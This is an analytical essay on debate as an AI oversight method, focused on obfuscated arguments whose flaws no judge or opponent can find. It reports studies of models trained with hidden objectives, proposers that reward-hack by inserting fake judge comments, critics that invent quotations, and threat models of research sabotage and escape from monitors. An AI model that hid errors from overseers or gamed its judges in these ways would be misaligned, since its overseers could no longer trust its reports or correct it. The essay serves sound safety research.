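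Auditing experiments test whether investigators can uncover something that a model does not disclose. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but that alone doesn't show how much access to the model's internals helped, because the same research also used techniques that don't need such access, such as having the model write the user's side of a conversation.

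In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared the tools more systematically. They trained each of 56 versions of an open-weight model to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model with one extra tool at a time and then made ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

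Tools that read or altered activations helped less. They raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions and had only the milder training against confessing. On models with tougher training against confessing, they made the investigator slightly worse. One tool pushed the activations in a direction associated with honesty, and success fell to 22.3%, partly because the models often admitted to misconduct they weren't guilty of.

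The investigator also didn't always understand what the tools found. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. A tool that breaks activations into recognizable features picked out the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about coding and puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one.

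Investigators checking for an obfuscated argument already have a hypothesis to test, namely that the model disbelieves the argument's conclusion. The poor results for internal tools are therefore only weak evidence against belief probes. The teams' success in 2025 isn't much evidence for belief probes either, because a hidden objective affects behavior. An investigator who suspects a model of flattery can ask it for an opinion and see whether it flatters, but a model that knows a conclusion about water pipes is false may never behave in a way that reveals this.

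### AIs that explain other AIs

People can't examine a model's billions of numbers, so they will probably rely more and more on AIs to explain them. Somebody then has to check the explanations. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that AI-generated research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest, and some of the work may rest on arguments that people can't evaluate. If the explaining AI shares its weights or training data with the AI it explains, the two may also make the same mistakes.

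*Prospects for Alignment Automation* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) proposes a way to reward explanations without anyone having to judge them. One AI develops a method for interpreting a target model. A second AI then uses the method on tasks the first hasn't seen, such as predicting which of several training examples would improve the target most. A computer can score the prediction because brute force can find the right answer, though this takes more computation. The first AI earns a reward only if its method makes the second more accurate or saves it computing power, not if its explanation merely sounds convincing.

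They estimate that about 25 such tasks would be enough. They rule out tasks where another model judges the result, because the AI would eventually learn that judge's biases instead of explaining the target. This rule excludes many of the questions that matter most for safety. They are also unsure how far the resulting methods would transfer. They expect the methods to help distinguish a model that underperforms on purpose from one that can't do the task, since this depends on much the same internal structure as the training tasks. They see less reason to expect the methods to reveal a plan that extends far beyond the length of any training input.

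One of the scored tasks could be to determine whether a model disbelieves a conclusion, provided that researchers know the model's belief from some other source. The AI's explanations would then have to work, not merely persuade. But the method would still be trained on cases that people can check, and would have to work on arguments that they can't. Pfau and Irving's proposal addresses the problem of trusting the explaining AI much better than this gap.

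Their forecast is also cautious. They expect, with 66% confidence, that interpretability research will become automated between 2027 and 2030. They see only a 5% chance that progress will reach a full translation of a model into terms people understand. They give a 35% chance to an account that reproduces a large part of the model's performance, and a 25% chance to separate tools for separate tasks, with no general insight. These tools might still include a good belief detector, but nobody could explain why it worked.

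### Giving the readings to a debate judge

A debate makes a belief detector easier to use. With a single adviser, people have to choose the score that counts as a lie, and false alarms can overwhelm them. If an adviser knowingly states a falsehood in one of every 1,000 answers, a probe that catches 94% of lies and flags 2% of honest answers will raise about 21 false alarms for each lie it catches. In a debate between two copies of a model that knows the answer, one debater defends a claim it believes is false, so the judge only has to see which debater has the higher score. With an AUROC of 98%, this comparison would identify the dishonest debater about 98% of the time, if the figure held for two debaters on the same question and the dishonest one had not come to believe its own claim.

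Developers could make the same comparison without a debate by having one model state each answer in turn. Hollinsworth and colleagues do something similar when they ask a model whether it was truthful, supply both "Yes" and "No" as its reply, and use the difference between the scores. The debate is still useful for finding flaws that the judge has missed, including some that the argument's author doesn't know about. Nanda recommends using interpretability this way, as one layer of protection that makes different mistakes from the other layers.

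Debaters could also use the readings as evidence. An honest debater that can't find the false step could point out that its opponent's activations look like those of a model that disbelieves its own answer. The opponent might reply that the probe is unreliable on such questions, and they could then debate how well it had worked on similar ones. The judge may find that dispute much easier to settle than one about 64 steps of physics.

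*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists the absence of obfuscated arguments among its key assumptions. Developers could test this assumption by running a probe on a sample of the conclusions judges had accepted. It would be a clear warning if the probe flagged many of them, but a lack of flags would be reassuring only if the probe had been shown to work on arguments whose flaws experts couldn't find.

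Using the readings in training is riskier. If they influence the judge's verdict and the verdict determines the reward, the debaters are trained against the detector, which can make it less reliable. Developers can avoid this by using the readings only for audits. But audits can only show that training is rewarding known falsehoods, and can't replace the training signal lost to obfuscated arguments.

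## Whether debate rewards hidden flaws more than other methods do

Audits can reveal that training rewards known falsehoods, but the training itself determines how many of them a model learns to produce. The best argument that obfuscation is special to debate is that debate would train models to obfuscate, whereas other methods would produce obfuscated arguments only by accident. In a debate with assigned sides, one debater can earn its reward only by getting the judge to accept a false answer. Its opponent will point out any flaw it can find, so after enough debates, models would learn to build false arguments whose flaws the opponent can't find. This fits the physics debates of 2020, in which Barnes and Christiano kept running into obfuscated arguments.

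An obfuscated argument gets past the usual check on a dishonest debater, which is the opponent, because the opponent can't name the false step. When asked after the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* whether rewarding good debaters would also reward manipulation, Julian Michael said that one has to rely on the other debater to point out the manipulation. He added that judges could accept arguments only from debaters who clearly follow rules of good faith, but an obfuscated argument breaks no obvious rule.

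### What a model gains by hiding an error

One way to compare the methods is to ask whether a model gains by making its error harder to locate. In the 64-step example, where the judge can check 8 steps, a single adviser gains nothing by hiding the flaw, because nobody is there to point it out. In a debate, the false argument can win only if its flaw is hidden.

| Method | Approval if an opponent could point to the flaw | Approval if no opponent could | Gain from hiding it |
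|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser or RLHF, 8 random checks | 87.5% | 87.5% | none |
| Debate, or RLHF with an equally good critic | 0% | 87.5% | 87.5 points |
| Process supervision, with a trained checker that catches 90% of ordinary errors and 10% of hidden ones | 10% | 90% | 80 points |
| Process supervision, with a person who judges every step correctly | 0% | 0% | none |
| 8 random checks and a probe that flags 94% of known falsehoods | 5% | 5% | none |

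In amplification, a model trained on approval to split questions into smaller ones would be in the same position as the single adviser. Prover-estimator debate is meant to remove the advantage that classic debate gives to hiding flaws.

Debate shares the incentive to hide errors from experts with any method that has an AI check an answer for errors and rewards the answer's author if the checker finds none. The training behind *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which rewards proofs that pass its verifiers' checks, is one example. But critics of debate are right that ordinary RLHF and consultancy lack this incentive, because there a lie that is easy to expose works as well as one that is hard to expose.

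This doesn't mean that those methods produce fewer false answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are sound, 45% contain a flaw that an opponent could point to, and 5% contain a flaw that nobody could point to. Suppose also that one round of training scales each kind's share of the answers in proportion to its approval rate.

| Kind of answer | Before training | After training with a single adviser | After training with debate |
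|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 53.3% | 92.0% |
| Flaw an opponent could point to | 45% | 42.0% | 0% |
| Flaw nobody could point to | 5% | 4.7% | 8.0% |

Debate raises the rate of hidden flaws from 5% to 8%, while false answers overall fall from 50% to 8%. This can happen without any AI intending it, because a model that is only trying to solve problems will still make some mistakes that its critics can't find, and training will reinforce those mistakes along with the sound answers.

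The problem is worse on questions where the model can't find a sound argument. Suppose 90% of its answers to these questions have ordinary flaws and 10% have hidden ones. Debate rewards only the answers with hidden flaws, so after one round they make up 100% of the answers. With a single adviser, the split stays at 90 to 10. The incentive argument is therefore strongest for questions at the limit of a model's ability.

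Researchers may also have noticed obfuscation in debates because hidden flaws make up a larger share of the errors there. With the same numbers, both methods approve equally many hidden flaws before any training. These are a tenth of the errors that an adviser gets past the judge, but all of the errors that get past a good opponent in a debate.

### Training debaters who have to defend a wrong answer

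If the incentive argument is right, its effect should be clearest when models are trained to argue assigned sides. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael (2024) trained an open model with 8 billion parameters in this way for *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Two copies of the model debated questions about a story that the judge couldn't read, one defending the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers trained it to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in the side it was defending. They trained consultants the same way, but without an opponent.

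The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts. Before that training, it agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy to beat.

Both kinds of training made the models win more often. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the consultant went from convincing the judge 36% of the time to 50%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, but showed no clear trend as the consultants improved.

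The researchers also built two stronger baselines from the same consultants. Judges were right 68% of the time with a single consultant. Averaging their verdicts on two separate consultancies, one for each answer, raised this to 72%. Accuracy rose to 75% when judges read both cases side by side, with neither consultant having seen the other's case, and to 77% with debate. So most of debate's lead over a single consultant came from showing the judge both cases. Rebuttals seemed to add very little, and verdicts were equally accurate in one-turn debates, where nobody could reply.

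That limits what the experiment can show about hidden flaws, because a dishonest debater has little reason to hide a flaw from its opponent if judges hardly react to rebuttals. Training did change how the models argued. By the end, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. Consultants quoted about 70% fewer, though this change was barely statistically significant, and almost everything they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. The debaters' success also carried over to a judge not used in training. Their win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, who had apparently learned what convinced one particular judge.

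The debaters defended false answers half the time, and they learned to use more evidence. But the model was small and had two rounds of training, and a quote could usually expose a flaw in its argument. The researchers don't rule out that stronger models would learn to make obfuscated arguments.

### Training debaters who choose their own answer

Developers can let a debater choose its own answer instead of assigning it a false one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model debated problems like those in a well-known American mathematics competition. (RLAIF is RLHF with a model in place of the human raters, and reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better.) One copy, the proposer, wrote a solution however it liked, and the other, the critic, commented on it. A weaker model,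 Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favored the proposer, it earned 0.75 points and the critic earned 0.25. The baseline had no critic, so it was open consultancy used for training, with much the same incentives as RLHF.

Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training directly on the correct answers produced 77.3% accuracy. The critic's two-point gain is small, but avoiding the later decline matters in practice because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training then.

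The proposer without a critic learned crude tricks. It inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic, and was doing so in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. It also declared problems flawed and adopted an authoritative tone. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

These results are evidence against the idea that false arguments arise only by accident under other methods, since a model without an opponent learned to get wrong answers approved. They also cast doubt on the claim that a hidden flaw is a dishonest model's best strategy. A model can impersonate the judge in one sentence but needs dozens of well-chosen claims to construct a hidden flaw, so it will probably learn the simpler tricks first. Hidden flaws would become more attractive once better judges and opponents had made those tricks useless, which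 is also when people would be most inclined to trust the method.

Kenton and colleagues also tested explicit instructions to mislead by telling some proposers to give a wrong final answer. At first the proposers complied, sometimes clumsily (one wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer"). After training, they solved the problems correctly, and their accuracy peaked at about the same level as with normal instructions. The researchers suspect that solving the problem was the easier way to win. The same thing happened in the baseline without a critic, so this is a reason to worry less about open formats in general, but it doesn't apply to problems the model can't solve.

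### The critic also has an incentive to mislead

Letting the proposer choose its answer moves part of the reward for defending falsehoods to the critic, who gains only when the judge rejects the solution, even if it is correct. In one set of instructions, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved the same way as critics told to attack.

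Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accept this. They don't mind if the critic lies, provided that the proposer learns to give correct answers, because developers would deploy only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as forcefully as possible regardless of guilt.

An obfuscated criticism of a correct solution therefore mainly threatens completeness, because it would deny reward to a good answer rather than win approval for a bad one. But if critics could do this to every solution, the reward would no longer favor correct answers.

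In the experiments, the critics used simpler methods. Without a word limit, they wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge gave too much weight to length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Even with a limit, critics facing a weakened judge invented quotations and accused the proposer of misreading the problem. Letting the proposer reply in a third turn made that judge's verdicts more reliable. Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with easier mathematics problems. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer in that experiment also became more accurate, but that the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

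A word limit may create a new way to hide flaws. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that it could keep the critic from explaining a subtle error, so the judge misses it. A proposer would then gain from making errors that take more than 150 words to explain. The critic knows where such an error is, so it isn't obfuscated, but the judge would still approve the solution.

Another test comes close to the case where a critic knows something is wrong but can't show it. The researchers trained critics using the correct answers. Those that only had to say whether a solution was right learned to do so accurately, but those that had to convince the judge of the truth improved very slowly. Obfuscated arguments would produce this pattern, but the researchers think the judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critics to learn from them. Pointing out a false step also wasn't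 enough to settle the verdict, because the judge had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning, and a flawed solution can still end in the right number.

### Choosing the arguments that survive

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested a substitute for training that takes fewer resources. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each criticism. A weaker judge scored the results, and the group calculated what would happen if each player used its highest-scoring attempt out of, for example, 10. On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge scored highest lowered accuracy without a critic but raised it with one.

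Choosing the surviving solutions should also favor those with flaws that no critic could explain. Apparently such flaws weren't common enough among the 50 solutions to outweigh the benefit. But this method can only choose among arguments that a model already writes, so it can't teach the model a new technique, such as the coin-flip construction. The main tests also covered only 28 questions, and the critics had to write without first thinking in private. They often raised several false objections before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had little reason to believe them.

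Choosing the best criticisms as well as the best solutions made no measurable difference. If an ordinary critic is good enough, developers wouldn't have to reward one for misleading the judge. But in early tests by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that didn't learn alongside the proposer did no better than no critic. There is also a theoretical reason for caution. Prover-estimator debate needs an opponent that knows what the prover knows, as Irving explained in reply to comments on the summary he wrote with Brown-Cohen. A proposer that keeps learning against a fixed critic could discover errors that this critic always misses, even if a better one would find them.

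### Prover-estimator debate in practice

Training models with prover-estimator debate would be an important test of whether it removes the reward for hidden flaws in practice. Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt in *When Debate Fails*. They used small Llama models, mostly with 1 billion parameters, to debate questions about long texts. The prover defended the claim that a certain answer was correct, and larger commercial models judged the final subclaims in place of people. They trained the estimator after every round of debates to give more accurate probabilities, and trained the prover every fifth round to earn more reward.

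Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its probabilities showed no steady improvement. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and its behavior hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters had similar problems, even though the largest trained for 120 rounds over four days. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

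Guan and Hou conclude that a protocol can reward honesty in theory without current training methods ever reaching the honest strategy. Their results don't establish their further claim that this failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale. They also list small models, shallow debates and unreliable verdicts among the likely causes, and we can't tell from a prover that barely changed where the incentives would have led it. A reward near zero is ambiguous too, because the theory predicts it for a dishonest prover facing a good estimator, but two models that haven't learned the game could also produce it.

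The experiment provides even less evidence about obfuscation, which Guan and Hou didn't measure. They acknowledge that their short debates excluded most situations in which it would arise. They planned to compare the protocol with ordinary debate and with a model that answers alone, but give no results for either. They don't think their findings refute the theory. Brown-Cohen and Irving had already warned that the protocol as written may be too restrictive for practical training, and suggested keeping only its main features.

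### Counting the errors that nobody can find

No study appears to have measured how often each method leads a model to make errors that nobody can locate. Irving wrote in 2025 that the experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem, and that his group hoped to build datasets designed to reveal it. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and asking whether a method gives the right answer with very high reliability. Showing a statistically significant lead over a baseline requires many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

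Experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues, where the correct answers are known, could supply part of the missing evidence. Researchers could collect the wrong solutions that judges accepted after each kind of training, give them to experts with plenty of time, and count those in which nobody finds a false step. If the model answers the same question correctly under neutral conditions, its wrong solution is less likely to be an honest mistake. Researchers would have to divide the count by the number of answers written rather than the number of errors accepted. A good opponent exposes the easy errors, so hidden flaws would make up a larger share of the accepted errors even if debate had produced no more of them.

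## Whether beating the alternatives is a sufficient defense of debate

Without such a count, nobody knows how many hidden flaws debate would let through. Someone who favors debate could reply that this doesn't matter much, because people have to use some oversight method and the others are no better. This is the comparative defense. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. Every alternative to debate also relies on a judge who can't check everything.
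2. A judge who hears an opponent can do anything that a judge without one can do.
3. Debate doesn't lead models to produce more flaws that nobody can find.
4. So debate handles obfuscated arguments at least as well as the alternatives.
5. So obfuscated arguments are no reason against using debate.

No complete published version of this argument has turned up, but people have argued for parts of it. Barnes and Christiano support the first premise for one alternative, amplification, because they described obfuscation as a possible limitation of both amplification and debate. Shah and colleagues write that bias is a problem for all oversight methods, but they mean habits such as favoring longer answers, not flaws that nobody can find. Julian Michael comes closest to the last step in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He concluded from the New York University experiments that, once models are strong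 enough, "we really should be using debate for hard tasks", though he warned that the evidence came from only one domain. He was comparing debate with consultancy on ordinary missed flaws.

Shah and colleagues also favor debate over the alternatives, but as a subject for research. The main alternative they have in mind is weak-to-strong generalization, where developers accept that human feedback is flawed and look for ways to make the model learn the intended behavior anyway. They are more hopeful about improving the feedback through debate than about controlling what a model learns from bad feedback. But they also set an absolute condition, writing that debate can't achieve its goal if an honest debater can't efficiently counter arguments made in bad faith.

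The first premise is true of every method that asks people about the steps of an argument, but not of a probe that reads a model's beliefs. The third premise is unproven, since debate gives models a reason to hide flaws. The second premise and the last step also have problems.

### Whether hearing an opponent can make a judge worse

In theory, a judge can't do worse in a debate than in a consultancy, because the judge can ignore the opponent and consider only one adviser's case. But reading the opponent's speeches takes time. If it leaves the judge time for only 6 checks instead of 8 in the 64-step example, and the opponent can't find the false step, the judge's chance of finding it falls from 12.5% to 9.4%. Shah and colleagues note that judging a debate is more demanding than ordinary rating, that people have limited patience and attention, and that model judges may need a lot of extra training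 to judge debates.

Judges may also leave the checking to the critic, as Elasky and colleagues found with their weaker judges. With an obfuscated argument, a judge who stops checking gives up the 12.5% chance of finding the false step and gains nothing. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, judges did worse after a debate than after reading separate advice from two models.

A judge who ignores the opponent doesn't fully turn a debate into a consultancy either, because training against an opponent changes the debater. The debater may have learned to hide its errors where no critic can find them, and it will still do so when the judge ignores the opponent.

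So a judge who hears an opponent can do as well as one who doesn't, but may not. Designers can help, for example by giving judges more time or training them to keep checking. The premise is best read as a design goal for debates.

Debate's advantage also depends on which alternative it is compared with. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, most of debate's lead over a single consultant disappeared when judges read two consultants' cases side by side. The researchers had trained each consultant to persuade a judge on its own, so we don't know how debate would compare with consultants trained to be read in pairs.

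### When the best method is not good enough

Suppose an AI submits plans that people can't fully check, and debate helps people judge those plans better than a single adviser does. They approve 20% of the unsound plans after a debate and 30% after hearing from a single adviser, and they approve every sound plan either way. Approving even one unsound plan would be a disaster.

After ten false plans, the chance of at least one disaster is 89% with debate and 97% with a single adviser. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) gives a formula for a "control half-life", the time until the chance of having avoided disaster falls to 50%. Here it is 3.1 false plans with debate and 1.9 with a single adviser, so debate's lead of 10 percentage points lengthens the half-life by about one false plan. To keep the chance of disaster below 1% over ten false plans, a method would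 have to approve false plans no more than about 0.1% of the time.

The overall chance of approval may also be higher than 20%. If the AI can revise and resubmit a rejected plan, and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of approval, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 67%. With the single adviser, it is 83%.

Whether debate's lead matters depends on how much harm a false plan does. Suppose the AI submits 100 plans, 90 sound and 10 false, and each sound plan is worth 1 unit. On average, 2 false plans are approved under debate and 3 under the single adviser.

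| Cost of one approved false plan | Net value with debate | Net value with a single adviser | Net value of using no plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +88 | +87 | 0 |
| 40 | +10 | −30 | 0 |
| 100 | −110 | −210 | 0 |

If a false plan does 1 unit of harm, either method will do. If it does 40, debate's lead is decisive, because the AI's plans are worth using only with debate. If it does 100, debate is still the better method, but people would do best to use none of the plans. The comparative defense leaves out the option of using none. It shows at most that people should choose debate if they are going to use one of the methods. It doesn't follow that there is "no reason against using debate" when the task needs more reliability than any method provides.

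The table also assumes that debate rejects no more sound plans than the alternative. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that judges did slightly worse in open debates than in open consultancies when the AI had chosen the correct answer. If debate rejected 5 of the 90 sound plans, it would score lower than the single adviser in the first row (83 against 87) but still score higher in the second (5 against −30).

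Safety standards in other industries are absolute in this sense. Engels and colleagues mention that the United States requires aircraft to have a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour, and nuclear reactors to have a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year. An airline can't meet the aircraft standard by showing that its planes crash less often than a competitor's.

### What a safety case needs from debate

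A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes what a developer would have to show to rely on debate. In their example, an AI agent does research for an AI company, and the main danger is that it sabotages the research, such as by reporting false results. The agent works in a datacenter with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours, replacing a week or two of human work, and then send back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacenter.

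The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a fixed limit, ε.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

None of these is a comparison with another oversight method. For the fourth, the developer assumes that every error does as much harm as it could, estimates how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research, and shows that the agent is very unlikely to take that many before the reset. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, sabotage requires 20 bad ones, and errors are independent. With an error rate of 3%, the agent makes at least 20 errors in about 98% of runs. At 2%, this falls to about 53% of runs, and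 at 1%, to about 0.3%. So a method that reduces the error rate from 3% to 2% is better than the alternative but still can't support the safety case.

Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim. Nobody can check directly whether the agent's answers are true, so the sketch compares debate with an ideal process called M. M writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each line of argument. Running M would take far too much computation, but the researchers hypothesize that its answers would mostly be true. Debate is supposed to reach nearly the same answers by following a single line of argument.

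M would expose an obfuscated argument because it examines every step, but a debate may accept it. If such arguments win, training will reward them, and the developer will no longer have a limit on the error rate. This problem remains even though human raters would accept the argument too. The developer in the example needs an error rate of about 1%, and learning that RLHF has a higher one doesn't reduce the error rate of debate.

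The sketch therefore requires a proof that whichever debate protocol the developer uses closely approximates M. In its own summary of the work, UK AISI lists three things that developers must add to debate to get a reliable training signal: a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human judgments, and a guarantee that the debaters aren't deliberately avoiding some strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced.

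The researchers also plan to put each finished paper through several debates and use it only if it passes them all. This could make a mediocre method very reliable. If a false paper has a 20% chance of passing each debate, and the results are independent, it will pass five in a row only 0.03% of the time. But the results won't be independent if nobody can find the flaw, because the paper would pass every debate for the same reason. Even if the judge checks 8 new randomly chosen steps of a 64-step argument in each debate, the false argument will pass all five about 51% of the time.

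All of this concerns a setting where a few errors do little damage. The researchers acknowledge that this probably won't be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. For those systems, the fourth claim fails by definition, and the third fails because developers can't correct a disastrous error by training on it afterwards. They also say their argument isn't strong with current techniques, even in the easier setting.

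### Debate's lead in four oversight games

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how well a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one by having language models play four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them. In Backdoor Code, an overseer looks for malicious behavior hidden in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters after three rounds.

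The researchers gave each model an Elo rating for each role, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points above another should win about 10 games out of 11. They then fitted lines relating these ratings to the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes. They used the lines to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher in general ability. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Success rates generally fell further as the gap grew.

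These estimates already assume that people oversee the strong system in the best number of stages. In each stage, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next stage. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall success rate is the product of the stages' success rates.

Elasky and colleagues cite this result as showing that debate had the highest success rate of the four protocols tested. It did, but a judge who tosses a coin is right in half of all debates, whereas random players almost never win the other games. Engels and colleagues point this out themselves, and their curve for Debate levels off at around 50%. Debate's 51.7% success rate is only 3.4% of the way from guessing to being right every time, and by that measure debate did worst of the four.

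Neither ranking is much help in choosing a method, because the four games do different jobs. A round of Mafia can't replace a debate about a physics question, for example. A more encouraging result for debate is that, on one set of questions, models with more general ability were better judges but no better at persuading judges. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attackers more than the overseers. If the result for debate held up, developers could make debate more reliable by using more capable judges. But on another set of questions, more capable models were hardly better judges, and the researchers didn't test arguments whose flaws the debaters couldn't find.

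### Testing for reliability instead of a lead

In 2025, Irving agreed with Barnes that researchers should test whether debate is very reliable, rather than whether it beats a baseline. He said he had recently made the same point to Pfau, because he thought this high standard set Barnes's experiments apart from some of the later ones. Irving considered the later experiments too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

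The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. In the study by Khan and colleagues, debate beat consultancy with human judges (88% accuracy against 78%), but the judges still got about one question in eight wrong with debate.

Debate can also beat consultancy overall while making errors from obfuscated arguments more common. Suppose that 100 consultancies produce 22 errors, 20 from missed flaws and 2 from obfuscated arguments. If 100 debates halve the errors from missed flaws, they produce 12 errors in total if the errors from obfuscation stay the same, and 14 if those errors double. Debate looks much better than consultancy in both cases, and an experiment of this size would be too small to distinguish between them.

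Barnes's standard also changes how many debates researchers need. To reliably detect a difference between 88% and 78% accuracy, they need roughly 220 sessions with each method. But if the true accuracy is 88%, 20 long debates have a 92% chance of including at least one failure, which the researchers can study closely. In the 2020 physics debates, the team found obfuscated arguments in much the same way, by looking into why judges went wrong.

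A few deep debates are therefore enough to show that a method falls short of a high standard, but showing that it meets one takes many more. For 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 debates without a mistake. A safety case requires showing that the method meets the standard, so someone would eventually have to fund experiments with many deep debates.

Pfau suggested a set of questions that would test how often debaters can find stable arguments. In each one, the judge has to decide whether a textbook proves theorem X using theorem Y. The debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. The dishonest debater may describe a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics doesn't settle the question. The debaters have to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer, and it isn't obvious what would count as independent pieces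 of evidence for that. Pfau meant these questions to stand in for research advice, which often rests on the same kind of taste.

### What defenders can say in reply

A defender of debate can fairly object that developers often have to use some AI plans. If a company is going to act on its AI's advice whatever anyone says, 2 approved false plans are better than 3, and debate saves it 100 units in the last row of the table. Pfau thought that current models already apply what they learn on checkable tasks to looser questions well enough to be useful. On this view, debate's practical value depends on the resources needed to make them do so more reliably. This compares debate with what developers would do anyway, which is the right comparison for their decision.

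But a better method can also change what people attempt. A company that trusts debate more may use it for twice as many plans. It would then approve 4 false plans out of 20, instead of 3 out of 10 with the worse method.

A second reply is that debate can end without a decision, which is a defense that doesn't depend on comparing it with other methods. In an update on its debate research, Anthropic (2023) proposed letting a debate end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case, so that an obfuscated argument wouldn't force the judge into a verdict. Prover-estimator debate is designed to give no answer when an argument is unstable. The safety case relies on this to keep the protocol safe even where stability fails, though the researchers add that the protocol won't be very useful if stability fails on a large share of the questions people care about.

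This is a better defense than the comparative one because, if it holds, debate gives few false answers however badly other methods do. But people still have to deal with the questions debate leaves unanswered. Suppose debate answers 60 of 100 questions with a 1% error rate, and people take the other 40 to a single adviser who is wrong 30% of the time. They end up with about 12.6 wrong answers, only 0.6 of them from debate. Debate's refusals make people safer only if people treat "no answer" as a reason not to act.

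Rejecting verdicts when the judge is unsure is less promising. Khan and colleagues found that debate was more accurate than consultancy at every threshold for rejecting verdicts, and that debate judges' confidence better predicted whether they were right. A confidence threshold would help with flaws that make a judge hesitate. But a judge who has seen opponents catch most flaws may be very confident in an obfuscated argument, in which case the threshold would let it through.

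The defender can also argue that debate doesn't have to be reliable enough on its own. The safety case researchers think several independent arguments might together make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. Shah and colleagues likewise want monitoring and access limits that prevent severe harm even if training has produced a misaligned model. Suppose debate approves 20% of bad plans, a second method approves 30%, and developers act only on plans that pass both. If the two methods' failures are unrelated, 6% of bad plans pass both, but if every bad plan that passes debate also passes the second method, 20% do.

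Combining oversight methods helps only if they fail on different plans, which a ranking of the methods doesn't show. A second method that approves only 20% of false plans adds nothing to debate if debate approves the same ones. For obfuscated arguments, the second method should not depend on anyone finding the false step. A rater who checks another 8 of the 64 steps would reduce the chance of approval only from 87.5% to 75%. A belief probe that missed 30% of false conclusions would instead reduce it to about 26%, if the probe worked on such arguments at all.
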